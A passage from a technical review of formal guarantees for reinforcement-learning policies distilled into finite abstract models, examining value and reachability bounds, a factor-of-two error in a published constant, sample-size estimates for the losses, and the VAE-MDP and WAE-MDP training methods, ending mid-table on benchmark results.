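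With ergodicity, ξ describes the states a user cares about. Delgrange and colleagues note that without it the guarantees apply only to bottom components, sets of states that a run cannot leave once it enters them. If a walking robot eventually falls into a pit and stays there, the stationary distribution puts all its weight on the pit. A model that predicts the pit perfectly but fails completely to predict the walk then has zero loss, and the bound correctly gives an average gap of zero. Restarting the robot after each fall, as most training environments do, gives the walk weight again.

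The proof assumes bounded rewards because the average gap could otherwise be infinite, and subtracting γ times infinity from both sides would prove nothing. Delgrange and colleagues rescale the rewards, which is easy if the original bounds are known. If they aren't, one can adjust the scale during training, but this makes the implementation more complicated.

**Preserved labels.** Only the reachability bound needs the premise that safe and unsafe states lie in different cells. A model with a single cell always has L_P = 0, because the next state is always in that cell, as the model predicts. The return bound also includes the reward loss, which is L_R = 1/4 for the single-cell model in the running example and gives a bound of 2.5. The reachability bound contains no reward loss, so without the premise it would certify this model as perfect. With the premise, the transition loss is zero only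 if the model gets the probability of moving between safe and unsafe states right in essentially every state that the policy visits.

The published losses compare the real effect of an action with its modelled effect, averaged over the actions of a single policy. That policy must choose its action from the cell alone, because otherwise it could not run in the finite model. If the original network acts in the real system while the distilled policy acts in the model, the two may choose different actions in the same state, and neither loss measures that difference.

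The derivation also permits running the original network, treating the result as a Markov chain without actions, and fitting a finite chain to it. The bound holds if L_R and L_P compare the two chains directly. But the network may then act very differently in two states of the same cell, and those differences affect the losses.

### A factor of two in the published constant

Delgrange and colleagues set K to the smaller of two numbers. The first is K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R is the largest difference between two rewards in the finite model and K_P is the largest total variation distance between the next-cell distributions of two cells. It is valid because it is the limit on span(V̂) given earlier for systems whose dependence on the starting state fades over time.

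The other number, max|r̂|/(1 − γ), bounds the absolute value of V̂, but a bound based on total variation requires the span. If V̂ runs from −50 to 50, its largest absolute value is 50, but moving probability from the worst cell to the best changes the expected value by 100 per unit of probability moved. The constant can therefore be too small by a factor of two.

The error can invalidate a certificate. The leaking example shows this if its rewards change sign, so that the real system earns −1/2 forever while the model leaks, with probability 0.001 per step, to a state with reward 1/2. At γ = 0.99 the true value is −50 and the model's value is −40.99. With the published constant of 50, the bound is 0.99 × 50 × 0.001/0.01 = 4.95, which would falsely certify a value of at least −45.94. Using the span of V̂, 90.99, instead gives a bound of 9.01 and a certified value of −50.00, which matches the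 true value. The real system has only one state, so it meets every premise, and its average gap is also its gap at the start.

The error probably goes back to DeepMDP. Gelada and colleagues use the usual definition of total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, but then equate it with the largest difference in expectation over all functions between −1 and 1, which is twice the total variation distance.

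Replacing the published constant, max|r̂|/(1 − γ), with the computed span(V̂) corrects the bound. Before the model is solved, (max r̂ − min r̂)/(1 − γ) can be used instead. The published constant is correct if the model's rewards all have the same sign, but scaling them to between −1/2 and 1/2 can make this constant too small, because it halves the largest absolute reward without changing the span relative to the range. The reachability bound is unaffected, since its values lie between 0 and 1. Any return bound that used the published constant needs recalculating, and its transition term may double.

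### The start state

A user who switches on a robot in state s₀ wants to know V(s₀), but a bound on the average gap may not hold at that state. Suppose a machine begins each job in a start-up state and returns to it after 1,000 steps on average, and never in fewer than 900. The model's reward is too high by 1 in the start-up state and exact everywhere else, and its transitions are exact. Then L_R = 0.001, and at γ = 0.99 the bound on the average gap is 0.1. The true average gap is also 0.1, because the errors all have the same sign. But the gap at the start-up state is 1, ten times as large.

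Certifying the average value is also of little use. Averaging the Bellman equation over ξ shows that the mean of V equals the mean reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Anyone with enough recorded steps to estimate the losses can estimate the mean reward from the same records, without a finite model. The average bound is informative because it limits the absolute gap between V̂ and V, so the two must be close in most of the states that the policy visits. By Markov's inequality, an average gap of at most 0.1 means that the gap exceeds 1 in at most 10 per cent of visits. For the machine, the gap exceeds 1 only in visits to the start, which are 0.1 per cent of the total.

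The published bounds for individual states divide by the stationary probability of the state:

|V(s) − V̂(φ(s))| ≤ (average gap)/ξ(s).

This holds because the average includes the state's own gap, weighted by ξ(s). Gelada and colleagues use the inequality to show that two states with similar representations have similar values, and Delgrange and colleagues use it to show the same for two states in the same cell. Both results contain the sum 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂). For the machine, the inequality gives a bound of 0.1/0.001 = 100, which is the largest gap possible when rewards lie in a range of length 1.

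On a continuous space, the result usually gives no information. In the running example, every state has stationary probability zero, so the right-hand side is always infinite. The same is true of any stationary distribution without point masses, which are single states with positive probability. For most of their paper, Gelada and colleagues assume discrete state spaces, where the problem need not arise, but certification is mainly of interest for continuous ones. Replacing ξ(s) with the probability density would not be valid, because measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 but leaves the gap unchanged.

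A region with positive probability gives a finite bound, but only on the average gap within the region. In the running example, suppose the start is uniformly random in the lowest eighth of the interval. The average gap over these starts is at most eight times the overall average. With two cells, this bound is 8 × 1.25 = 10, which is vacuous because no gap can be larger than 10. With eight cells it is 2.5, while the true average is 0.14. The worst-case bound of 0.625 is tighter and covers every state.

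### Episodic tasks

Training usually proceeds in episodes, in which the agent acts until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time, and then starts again. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this structure to obtain a bound for the start of an episode. They assume that the system has a single reset state, that every run reaches it with probability 1 under any policy, and that the next state is always drawn from the start distribution. The finite model has its own reset state, and φ maps the system's reset state to it.

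The reset state is a point mass even if all other states form a continuum. The system visits it once per episode, so 1/ξ(reset) is the mean episode length, which we can call T. Dividing the average reachability bound by ξ(reset) gives a gap of at most T · γ · L_P/(1 − γ) at the reset state. The value at the reset state is γ times the expected value at the start of an episode, in the real system and in the model alike. The gap in the expected start value is therefore at most

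T · L_P/(1 − γ).

If the model has the correct reward in the reset state, the same argument works for return, with L_R + γ · K · L_P in place of γ · L_P and a final division by γ. Both results hold for the average over the start distribution, and they cover an individual start only if every episode begins in the same state.

The first inequality in the 2024 work's proof is too broad. It bounds the gap at s by the average gap divided by the probability of any region that contains s, which fails if the gap is concentrated at s itself. The theorem still holds because it uses the inequality only for the reset state.

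Because of the factor T, the bound is useful only if the transition loss L_P is very small. With episodes of 200 steps and γ = 0.99, the start bound is 20,000 · L_P, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 in a discounted probability requires L_P to be at most 0.000005. Delgrange and colleagues report estimates between 0.48 and 0.78 for their policies.

Much of this factor is avoidable (author's derivation). Let τ be the number of steps from one reset to the next. The gap at the reset state is at most the expected sum of the discounted one-step errors up to the next reset, plus E[γ^τ] times the same gap again. Without the discount weights, the expected sum of errors over an episode is T times their average over ξ. Solving for the gap gives

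gap at the reset state ≤ T · (L_R + γ · K · L_P)/(1 − E[γ^τ]).

The new bound differs only in replacing 1 − γ with 1 − E[γ^τ]. Since τ is at least 1, it is never worse, and for episodes much longer than the effective horizon it removes nearly the whole factor 1/(1 − γ). In the 200-step case, the start bound for reachability falls from 20,000 · L_P to 231 · L_P, and the permitted loss rises to 0.0004. For the machine with the faulty start-up reward, where the start-up state can serve as the reset state, the bound falls from 100 to almost exactly 1, the true gap.

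An analyst can also avoid dividing by a probability by averaging L_R and L_P over the discounted occupancy from s₀, the distribution in the exact gap equation, instead of over ξ. Then (L_R + γ · K · L_P)/(1 − γ) bounds the gap at s₀ directly, and the proof needs neither ergodicity nor a reset state with positive probability. In the running example this gives the bounds already found for x = 0, which are 1.49 with two cells and 0.420 with eight. However, the analyst must be able to start runs in s₀, and the bound covers only that state. This version is preferable to the stationary one for certifying a single known start.

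### Rare states and changed starts

Gelada and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model's values may be inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a good policy makes dangerous states rare. If a robot spends one step in 10,000 near the edge of a platform, a model can be completely wrong about what happens there and add only 0.0001 to the transition loss. At γ = 0.99, this raises the bound on the average return gap by at most 0.99, on a scale where the largest gap is 100. The error near the edge can be many times larger, and the average bound gives no useful limit on it, so a user can't use the bound to judge how well the policy recovers after a slip.

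The weights are also specific to one policy in one environment. If a robot never goes near the edge in testing, the model is unconstrained there. If a stronger wind later pushes the robot towards the edge, the losses from testing contain no information about the states it now reaches.

A new start distribution can have the same effect. Delgrange and colleagues meet this problem when they train separate policies to cross the rooms of a building and use a planner to choose the policy for each room. During training, the designer chooses each room's start distribution. In the assembled building, the robot's position on entering a room depends on the planner and on the policies used before. Delgrange and colleagues warn that in the worst case the losses from training and those in the assembled system may be "completely unrelated".

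They prove that the training losses still bound the overall loss if the starting states used in training cover the states in which the robot will later enter. The bound also includes the error in the model's prediction of those entry states. If training and use produce the same set of entry states, the bound's main factor is the largest ratio between the old and the new probability of any entry state, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 1,000 states, this factor is about 10⁴¹. On a continuous space, it has no finite value unless the ratio is exactly 1.

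For a single task with a fixed policy, a far smaller factor is enough (author's derivation). Each start state has an expected total of reward and transition errors over the episode that begins there, and this total is never negative. If the new distribution makes no start state more than c times as likely as before, the mean total per episode therefore grows by a factor of at most c. When c is 1.1, it grows by at most 10 per cent, however many states there are. If the new distribution includes start states that the old one never produced, c is infinite, and the analyst has to measure the errors again.

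## Estimating the error from sampled experience

The average value bound limits the value gap in terms of two averages, the reward loss L_R and the transition loss L_P. When the dynamics are unknown, an analyst cannot compute these losses but can estimate them from recorded runs of the distilled policy. The estimates can be too low by chance, so a certificate built on them has to allow for that.

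### Probably approximately correct guarantees

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee states that an estimate lies within a permitted error ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the failure probability. The probability comes from the random sampling of runs. If 1,000 analysts each record their own runs and use β = 0.005, on average at most five of them will get an estimate that is off by more than ε. An analyst can't tell from their own runs whether their estimate is one of these.

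Such guarantees usually come from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent observations lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expected value, their average differs from that value by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The inequality requires no other information about the distribution, so it suits an unknown environment.

### The estimators and their bias

Delgrange and colleagues (2021) run the distilled policy and compare each recorded step with the model. They estimate L_R as the average absolute difference between the observed and modelled rewards. They estimate L_P as the average of 1 − P̂ over all steps, where P̂ is the model's probability for the observed next cell.

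The second estimator does not converge to L_P in general. L_P averages the total variation distance between the actual and modelled distributions of the next cell from a state s. A run on a continuous space typically visits s only once and so records a single next cell. Estimating these distances would require a simulator that can return to each of many states and draw many next states from it.

The estimator avoids this by working with an upper bound on L_P. Let A be any set of cells, and suppose the observed next cell is c. If c is in A, the observation counts as 1 for A, and 1 − P̂(A) is at most 1 − P̂(c). If c is not in A, it counts as 0, and 0 − P̂(A) is at most zero. In both cases the difference is at most 1 − P̂(c). Averaging over the true distribution of c gives

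P(A | s) − P̂(A | φ(s)) ≤ average of 1 − P̂(c | φ(s)).

This holds for every set A, including the one with the largest difference, which defines the total variation distance. One observed next cell per step is therefore enough, so the error can be estimated from an ordinary recording, and the bias is conservative.

The size of the bias has a simple formula (author's derivation). At each state, the estimator exceeds the true distance on average by

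Σ min(P, P̂) · (1 − max(P, P̂)),

where the sum runs over next cells. If the model is exact, the true distance is zero and the formula gives 1 − ΣP², the probability that two independent draws of the next cell differ. An exact model of a fair coin flip between two cells has an estimated loss of 0.5, and with 100 equally likely next cells the estimate is 0.99.

The bias disappears when the state and action determine the real next cell. If the system always moves from s to a cell to which the model gives probability 0.6, the true distance at s and its estimate are both 0.4. A model that spreads its probability widely therefore causes a bias only where the real system is also random. Delgrange and colleagues attribute part of their estimated loss to this spread, measured by the entropy of P̂, and expect the true loss to be lower in practice. But apart from restarts, standard simulators such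 as cart-pole and mountain-car are deterministic, so the transition losses estimated on them are almost entirely real.

The reward estimator has a similar bias if the reward depends on the next state. For example, if the reward is 1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability and the model correctly predicts an average of zero, the true L_R is zero but the estimate is 0.5.

### How many steps the estimates need

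Each of the two estimates can be too high or too low, and each of these four failures has probability at most exp(−2nε²). All four together stay below β if

n ≥ ln(4/β)/(2ε²).

Delgrange and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and β = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but an error of 0.01 in both losses becomes large in the value bound, which multiplies it by (1 + γK)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and K = 50, this factor is 5,050, so the error adds 50.5 to the bound, while the gap itself can be at most 100.

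Reducing this addition to 0.5 requires estimating both losses to within about 0.0001. The number of steps grows with the inverse square of the error, so it rises to about 340 million. K = 50, the published constant for rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, can be too small by a factor of two. With K = 100, the requirement is 1.3 billion steps. If the solved model has a span of only 5, the requirement falls to 4.7 million, so it helps to compute the span before planning the recording. More steps reduce only the sampling error, not the losses themselves or the bias.

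The analyst must also fix the model before recording the steps, because training fits P̂ to the steps it uses and they can't then be used to estimate the error. Choosing among several models by their estimates causes a milder version of the same problem, since the lowest estimate may be low by luck. Delgrange and colleagues compute the estimates throughout training and use them, together with the policy's performance, to select a model. A valid guarantee for the selected model needs either fresh runs or a smaller β for each candidate. Dividing β by the number of candidates is enough, and for 100 candidates this raises the number of steps required from 33,400 to about 56,500.

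### Finer cells and a worse certificate

In the running example, L_P is zero with both two and eight cells, but the estimate is 0.5 however long the run. From every cell, the model gives probability 1/2 to each of two next cells, and the real chain always enters one of them, so every observation of 1 − P̂ is exactly 0.5.

With two cells, the published constant K is 0.5 and the bound on the average gap is (0.125 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5)/0.1 = 3.5. With eight cells, L_R falls from 0.125 to 0.03125, but K rises to 4.375 and the bound becomes (0.03125 + 0.9 × 4.375 × 0.5)/0.1 = 20. Refining the model therefore makes an already weak bound vacuous, because no gap in this example can exceed 10.

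Replacing the published constant with the span of the solved model, 1.31, lowers the eight-cell bound to 6.2. That makes the bound informative again, but it is still worse than the two-cell bound. The last column of the table gives the limit as the analyst keeps halving the cells. All the bounds leave out the sampling error.

| | Two cells | Eight cells | Ever finer cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.27 | 0.085 | 0 |
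| Bound from the true losses | 1.25 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Bound from the estimates, with the computed span | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Bound from the estimates, with the published K | 3.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

The single-cell model gives a better certificate than any of these. Its estimated transition loss is zero, like its true loss, so its bound stays at 2.5. An analyst who picks the number of cells by the certified bound would therefore choose this model, even though it assigns every state a value of zero and so doesn't show which states are good.

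The estimate stays at 0.5 here because the chain has only two possible next states. With continuously distributed noise, the next state can fall in more cells as the cells get smaller, and the estimate approaches 1 even if the model is exact.

A simulator that can return to a given state offers a partial way out (author's derivation). Draw two next cells c₁ and c₂ independently from the same state and action, and compute

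Z = [1 if c₁ = c₂, otherwise 0] − P̂(c₁) − P̂(c₂) + ΣP̂².

The expected value of Z is Σ(P − P̂)², which is zero exactly when the model is right. If m is the average of this quantity over the visited states and N is the number of cells, then L_P is at most ½√(N · m). In the eight-cell example, about 11 million independent pairs with an average Z of zero would certify a transition loss below 0.05 at 99.5 per cent confidence. The bound on the average gap would then be about 0.9 instead of 6.2. However, the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the number of cells, so a model with 2¹⁶ cells would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ pairs for the same accuracy.

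### Steps of one run are not independent

The sample sizes above rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent observations, but successive steps of one run need not be independent. The proof in the 2021 work relies on the claim that an ergodic system converges to its stationary distribution ξ, so each recorded step "can be considered to be drawn independently" from ξ in the limit. Convergence means that a single step far into the run has distribution ξ, but that step can still depend on the one before it. Ergodicity ensures that the averages eventually converge to the right values, but it doesn't give the rate of convergence, which determines how many steps are needed.

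Suppose a robot works in two halls and switches between them with probability 0.00001 per step. The model predicts every transition correctly in one hall and assigns probability zero to every transition that occurs in the other, so the true L_P is 0.5. Over 33,400 steps, the robot stays in the hall where it started with probability 0.72. If it is equally likely to start in either hall, an analyst has a 36 per cent chance of recording only correct predictions and estimating a loss of zero, whereas the advertised failure probability is 0.5 per cent.

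Delgrange and colleagues (2024) again apply Hoeffding's inequality to a single run, which they assume starts in the stationary distribution. This assumption removes the error from an unusual start, but the method still fails in the two-hall example, where the start is stationary.

If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps and starts afresh, the episodes are independent, and the average loss over each one is a single observation between 0 and 1. The analyst then needs 33,400 episodes rather than 33,400 steps, or about 6.7 million steps in total.

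For a known start state s₀, random stopping works better (author's derivation). Each run starts in s₀ and stops with probability 1 − γ after each transition, and only its last transition is kept. The last transition is number t, counting from zero, with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the kept transitions are independent draws from the discounted occupancy. At γ = 0.99, each draw takes 100 steps on average, so 33,400 draws take about 3.3 million. The resulting bound applies to s₀ and needs no assumption about how quickly the system settles. However, limiting the addition to the value bound to 0.5 takes about 34 billion steps.

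The 2024 work's bound for the start of an episode also uses the mean episode length, which Delgrange and colleagues estimate from the same run. By their sample-size formula, about 18,400 steps are enough to estimate this length to within 0.01 steps with 95 per cent confidence. That cannot be right, because if episodes last 200 steps on average, the recording contains only about 92 of them. If their lengths have a standard deviation of 50 steps, the average of 92 is typically off by about 5 steps. The mistake is in a line of the proof that treats exp(a · b) as exp(a) · exp(b). Complete, independent episodes again give a valid estimate. With a time limit of 400 steps, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 11,800 of them to estimate the mean to within 5 steps with 95 per cent confidence.

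The other repair keeps the single run and uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) proves it for general state spaces, and *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a shorter proof. The inequality uses a mixing rate λ, which measures how strongly the current state predicts the next one. For any quantity with mean zero over ξ, the best prediction of its next value from the current state has a root-mean-square size at most λ times that of the quantity itself. If the steps are independent, λ is 0.

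The inequality multiplies the exponent by (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), so the number of steps has to grow by a factor of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

| λ | Factor | Steps for ε = 0.01, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33,400 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 635,000 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 6.7 million |
| 0.99998 (the two halls) | about 100,000 | 3.3 billion |

No smaller factor works for all chains. The worst case is a chain that repeats its current state with probability λ at each step and otherwise draws a new state from ξ. The inequality covers only quantities that depend on the current state, but 1 − P̂ also depends on the next state. Bounding this extra randomness separately increases the number of samples needed by about a fifth at λ = 0.99 (author's derivation).

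The main difficulty is knowing λ. As Kachaiev points out, any upper bound on λ will do, but for an unknown environment there may be no proven one. Estimating λ from the run is circular, because a recording from one hall gives no evidence that another exists. λ can also equal 1 even in a harmless system. In the running example, the second binary digit of the next state always equals the first digit of the current state, so the current state predicts it perfectly. λ is then 1, and the inequality gives no guarantee for any number of steps.

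The run must also start in the stationary distribution ξ or close to it. If the actual start distribution makes no state more than M times as likely as ξ does, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of M. When the run starts from one fixed state of a continuous space, usually no finite M satisfies this condition.

### Running the policy instead

A user who wants to know V(s₀) can also run the policy from s₀ many times and average the discounted returns. With rewards between −1/2 and 1/2 and γ = 0.99, returns lie in a range of length 100. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

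ln(2/0.005) × 100²/(2 × 0.5²) ≈ 120,000

runs for an error of 0.5 at 99.5 per cent confidence. Cutting every run off after 1,077 steps adds a truncation error of at most 0.001. The total is about 130 million steps, fewer than half of the 340 million for the losses.

The 340 million steps make the sampling error in the bound small, but the bound still includes the losses themselves, multiplied by the effective horizon. The average of the runs, by contrast, has no abstraction error. Each run starts afresh, so the runs are independent and no mixing rate is needed. Averaging runs also works on the original network, so the user doesn't have to replace it with a distilled policy.

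Even 130 million steps is more than necessary. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that runs of equal length use a fixed number of steps inefficiently, because discounting makes early rewards matter more. It derives a schedule of different run lengths that minimises a Hoeffding-type confidence interval. This schedule depends only on the discount factor and is fixed before the first run. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) proposes an adaptive schedule instead.

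Random stopping is a simple scheme of this kind (author's derivation). Each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every reward, and its estimate is the last reward divided by 1 − γ. The expected value of this estimate is exactly V(s₀), so there is no truncation error. The range still has length 100, so 120,000 runs are again enough, but they now average 100 steps each, or 12 million steps in total.

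Statistical model checking estimates probabilities and expected rewards from random runs of an executable model. According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), tools often fail to deliver true PAC guarantees because they compute confidence intervals from the central limit theorem, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely many runs. Suppose a policy earns the maximum return of 50 except in one run in 1,000, where it earns −50. With probability 0.37, a sample of 1,000 runs contains no bad run. The measured variance is then zero and the interval contains only 50, while the true value is 49.9. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem by using the known range of returns instead of the measured variance. Finding such a range can be a serious problem for undiscounted rewards, but discounting provides one whenever the individual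 rewards are bounded.

### What the finite model offers in exchange

Direct runs are plainly the better method for estimating one number for one policy from one start state. The reason to build a finite model is that it can be reused. Delgrange and colleagues (2023) describe the strength of this approach as providing an abstract model on which the user can "check any desired agent property". Once the analyst has bounds on the losses, they hold for every question. The same L_P limits the average error in the return and in the discounted probability of reaching any set of states that the labels describe, including sets that nobody had in mind when the data were recorded.

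One set of direct runs can be used to estimate many averages for the same start state. Guaranteeing 1,000 averages at once, each with a range of 100 and an error of 0.5, takes only about 2.2 times as many runs as guaranteeing one. However, the user must choose the averages before looking at the runs, and every new start state needs new runs. Solving the finite model gives a value for every cell in a single computation, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits the average error over the visited states rather than the error at each start state.

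A user can also inspect a finite model by searching for the most probable path to a failure, finding the cells where the risk rises sharply, or passing the model to a standard verification tool such as PRISM or Storm. Even a large collection of runs rarely contains enough unlikely failures to reveal a pattern. Until the losses are small, anything the user finds in the model is a hypothesis about the real system, which a few targeted runs can test.

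Finally, finite models can be combined, and the planner in the 2024 work by Delgrange and colleagues relies on this. Because the rooms of the building have a similar structure, nine rooms need only four policies, one per exit direction, instead of 36, one per room and direction. The discounted value of crossing several rooms is the product of the values for each room, so a planner can compare routes without new runs, whereas an analyst using only direct runs would have to test each route separately.

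Their results also show that such a composition can be far from the real system. In a building of three by three rooms where the agent starts with three life points, the composed model predicts a discounted value of 0.434 for reaching the goal, while 30 runs averaged 0.010. Across the five settings they report, the prediction is between 1.8 and about 760 times the observed average, although they describe the two as close in the introduction. The value bound is vacuous with the transition losses estimated for these room models, so it could not rule out errors of this size, which the 30 direct runs revealed.

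## Learning the finite model and a policy that runs on it

The bounds so far assume that the cells, the finite model and the distilled policy are given. An analyst can draw cells by hand for two state variables, but hardly for eight. Delgrange and colleagues published two methods, in 2021 and 2023, that train neural networks on recorded runs of an existing policy to divide the state space into cells. Each method produces the cells, the model and the distilled policy together.

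### From recorded runs to a finite model

Training requires a simulator and a policy that already works. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Both methods store up to a million steps in a buffer. They start training after 10,000 steps and update the networks on a random batch of 128 stored steps after every 16 new ones.

An encoder network turns each state into a short string of bits, and each string is one cell. For CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, nine bits give 512 cells. Some bits are reserved for labels. In the 2023 version for CartPole, three of the nine record whether the cart is too far out, whether the pole leans too far, and whether the episode has just ended. The encoder sets the other six bits, but a known rule sets these three, so no cell can mix safe and unsafe states, as the reachability bound requires.

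**Relaxed bits.** To produce a bit, the encoder computes a number z and outputs 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent can't train through this step, because a small change in z almost never changes the bit. The 2023 method therefore replaces the bit during training with

1/(1 + exp(−2z/λ)),

where λ is a setting called the temperature. For z = 0.5, the result is 0.82 at λ = 2/3 and 0.99995 at λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary bit again. Random bits work the same way, except that training first adds random noise to z, and a similar formula covers a choice among several actions. The networks thus train on fractional bits, and the finite model exists only after rounding, so an analyst has to measure its errors after rounding too.

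One network takes a cell's code and an action and outputs probabilities for the next code. Another predicts the reward. As a table, the CartPole model has 512 × 512 × 2 = 524,288 transition probabilities. The 2023 model for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, has 16,384 cells and three actions, which makes about 805 million. Delgrange and colleagues wrote their own value-iteration program that uses the network's encoding of the cells.

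The distilled policy is a final network that maps each code to probabilities over a few abstract actions. If the real actions are continuous, such as torques, a decoder maps the code and the abstract action to a real action. Because the decoder receives the code, the same abstract action can produce different torques in different cells.

### The variational method and its collapse

The 2021 method, VAE-MDP, is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data into random codes and reconstruct the data from them. Training minimises the sum of two terms, the distortion and the rate. The distortion measures how poorly the networks reconstruct the next state, the action and the reward from the codes. The rate measures how far the model's prediction of the next code is from the encoder's output for the real next state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average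 logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. The negative of the sum is a lower bound on the average log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded runs.

The rate is closely related to the transition loss. If the encoder is deterministic and the model predicts the next code from the present code and action, the one-step divergence is −ln P̂, where P̂ is the model's probability for the observed next code. Since 1 − P̂ never exceeds −ln P̂, the rate is at least as large as the estimated transition loss (author's derivation). Delgrange and colleagues claim only that the divergence is a good proxy in practice, and they warn that minimising it does not necessarily deliver the guarantees. Their encoder is random during training, and the recorded steps come mainly from the original policy, whereas the certificate concerns the distilled one.

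Minimizing the rate can also make the model useless. If the encoder gives every state the same code, the model predicts the next code with certainty and the rate is zero. This failure, known as posterior collapse, produces the single-cell model that has no transition loss and no information about the state. When trained on CartPole without countermeasures, the encoder mapped every state to one code, and with an ordinary buffer it still used only two codes.

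Delgrange and colleagues prevent the collapse with three changes. They give the rate a weight that rises slowly from zero to one. They add a reward for spreading states over many codes, which fades as training proceeds. They also sample recorded steps unevenly, favouring either states with rarely used codes or steps the networks handle badly. The first phase of training then mostly spreads states over the codes. In the CartPole run that Delgrange and colleagues analysed in 2023, the encoder was close to fully random in this phase, and useful distillation began only after about 400,000 steps.

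The 2021 model also has the weakness that it draws each bit of the next code independently. The 2023 work gives an example with three bits, the first for "goal" and the second for "unsafe". From the starting state, the system moves to 100 with probability 1/2 and to 010 and 011 with probability 1/4 each. Matching each bit separately gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 that the bits are 1. Multiplying these gives the code 100 a probability of only 3/16, and gives a total of 6/16 to codes that represent no state, including some that are both goal and unsafe. The total variation distance from the true distribution is 9/16 (author's arithmetic), even though each bit has the right probability.

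In the 2021 experiments, Delgrange and colleagues avoided this by counting transitions in 200,000 simulated steps instead of using the learned transition network. That is a small sample for the larger models. Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing itself up, has 8,192 cells and three actions, or about eight steps per cell-action pair on average. LunarLander then had 65,536 cells and five actions, which leaves less than one step per pair. The policy visits only some of these pairs, but the counts for the rarer ones must still give poor estimates.

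### Putting the losses into the objective

The 2023 method, WAE-MDP, replaces the divergence with Wasserstein distances. It starts from the distribution of single steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, that the original policy produces in the long run. Training tries to bring the steps that the finite model generates under the distilled policy close to this distribution. The resulting objective is

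reconstruction error + L_R + β · (steady-state term + L_P),

with weights β between 10 and 100 in the experiments. The reconstruction error covers states and actions. L_R and L_P are the reward and transition losses, here averaged over the original policy's visits. The steady-state term compares the codes and actions from real runs with those the model produces when it runs by itself under the distilled policy. Without this term nothing would tie the distilled policy to the original one.

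Training computes the two terms in brackets using two additional networks, called critics. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest possible difference between a function's averages under them, among functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. Training adjusts each critic to maximize this difference and the other networks to reduce it. The critics are updated 5 to 20 times for each update of the model.

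This objective resists collapse because it compares the overall distribution of codes rather than the code of each state. In the model's long-run distribution, every unreserved bit is a fair coin flip, so an encoder that used only a few codes would make the steady-state term large. The encoder can also be deterministic from the start. To capture the dependence between bits, the model predicts them one after another, each given the bits before it. In the three-bit example, it can reproduce the true distribution by predicting "goal" with probability 1/2, then "unsafe" exactly when "goal" is 0, and then the third bit with probability 1/2 if the state is unsafe.

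Delgrange and colleagues prove that if the recorded runs come from the distilled policy, the objective contains exactly the losses in the bounds. But training mostly uses runs of the original policy. Even with runs of the distilled policy, the values of L_P during training would not be certificates, because a critic searches a limited family of functions and may miss the largest difference, which would underestimate the loss. A certificate therefore requires running the finished distilled policy and estimating the losses from those runs.

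### Why the certificate excludes the original network

The original network can't run in the finite model because it chooses its action from the exact state rather than the cell. During training, the methods therefore run the original policy in the real environment and pass its actions to the model. Delgrange and colleagues point out that this parallel execution rules out ordinary verification, because the model then can't run without the environment. The distilled policy needs only the cell, so it can run in both the model and the environment.

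Even when one policy closely imitates the other, a certificate for one does not carry over to the other. Suppose the two policies can be run side by side so that they choose different actions with probability at most 1 per cent in every state. With rewards in a range of length 1 and γ = 0.99, their values can differ by about 50 out of a possible 100, because a single different action can change all later rewards (author's arithmetic). The experiments compare the two policies by their average return over 30 episodes, which is a fair test of usefulness but does not provide a guarantee.

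A slightly different action can take the distilled policy into states that the original policy never visits, where no steps were recorded. For Acrobot and Pendulum, Delgrange and colleagues therefore let the distilled policy choose half of the actions at first and reduced its share over time. They also used more robust original policies for these two tasks, and they recommend training such policies from random starting states. In 2023 they reported that policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for robotics simulators, were still laborious to distil.

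### The benchmark results

Both papers use the same five small control tasks. CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar (where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill) have discrete actions. Their original policies come from DQN, which learns the value of each action. Pendulum and LunarLander have continuous actions, and their policies come from SAC, which learns a stochastic policy directly. Delgrange and colleagues trained five models per task with different random seeds.

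The 2021 models had between 512 and 65,536 cells. The distilled policies eventually matched the original policies' returns, reward losses were low, and most estimated transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues mistakenly describe these losses as guaranteed upper bounds on the value difference, but their theorem multiplies the transition loss by at least γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99.

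The 2023 method distilled policies up to ten times faster and, according to Delgrange and colleagues, generally gave better models. The table shows their verification results at γ = 0.99 for one model per task, chosen for the best trade-off between return and losses.

| Task | State variables | Cells | Model actions | Training steps | L_R | L_P | Measured return gap | Failure value in the model |
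|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 2 | 120,000 | 0.0050 | 0.3996 | 3.71 | 0.0317 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 2 | 232,000 | 0.0142 | 0.3823 | 2.84 | 0 |
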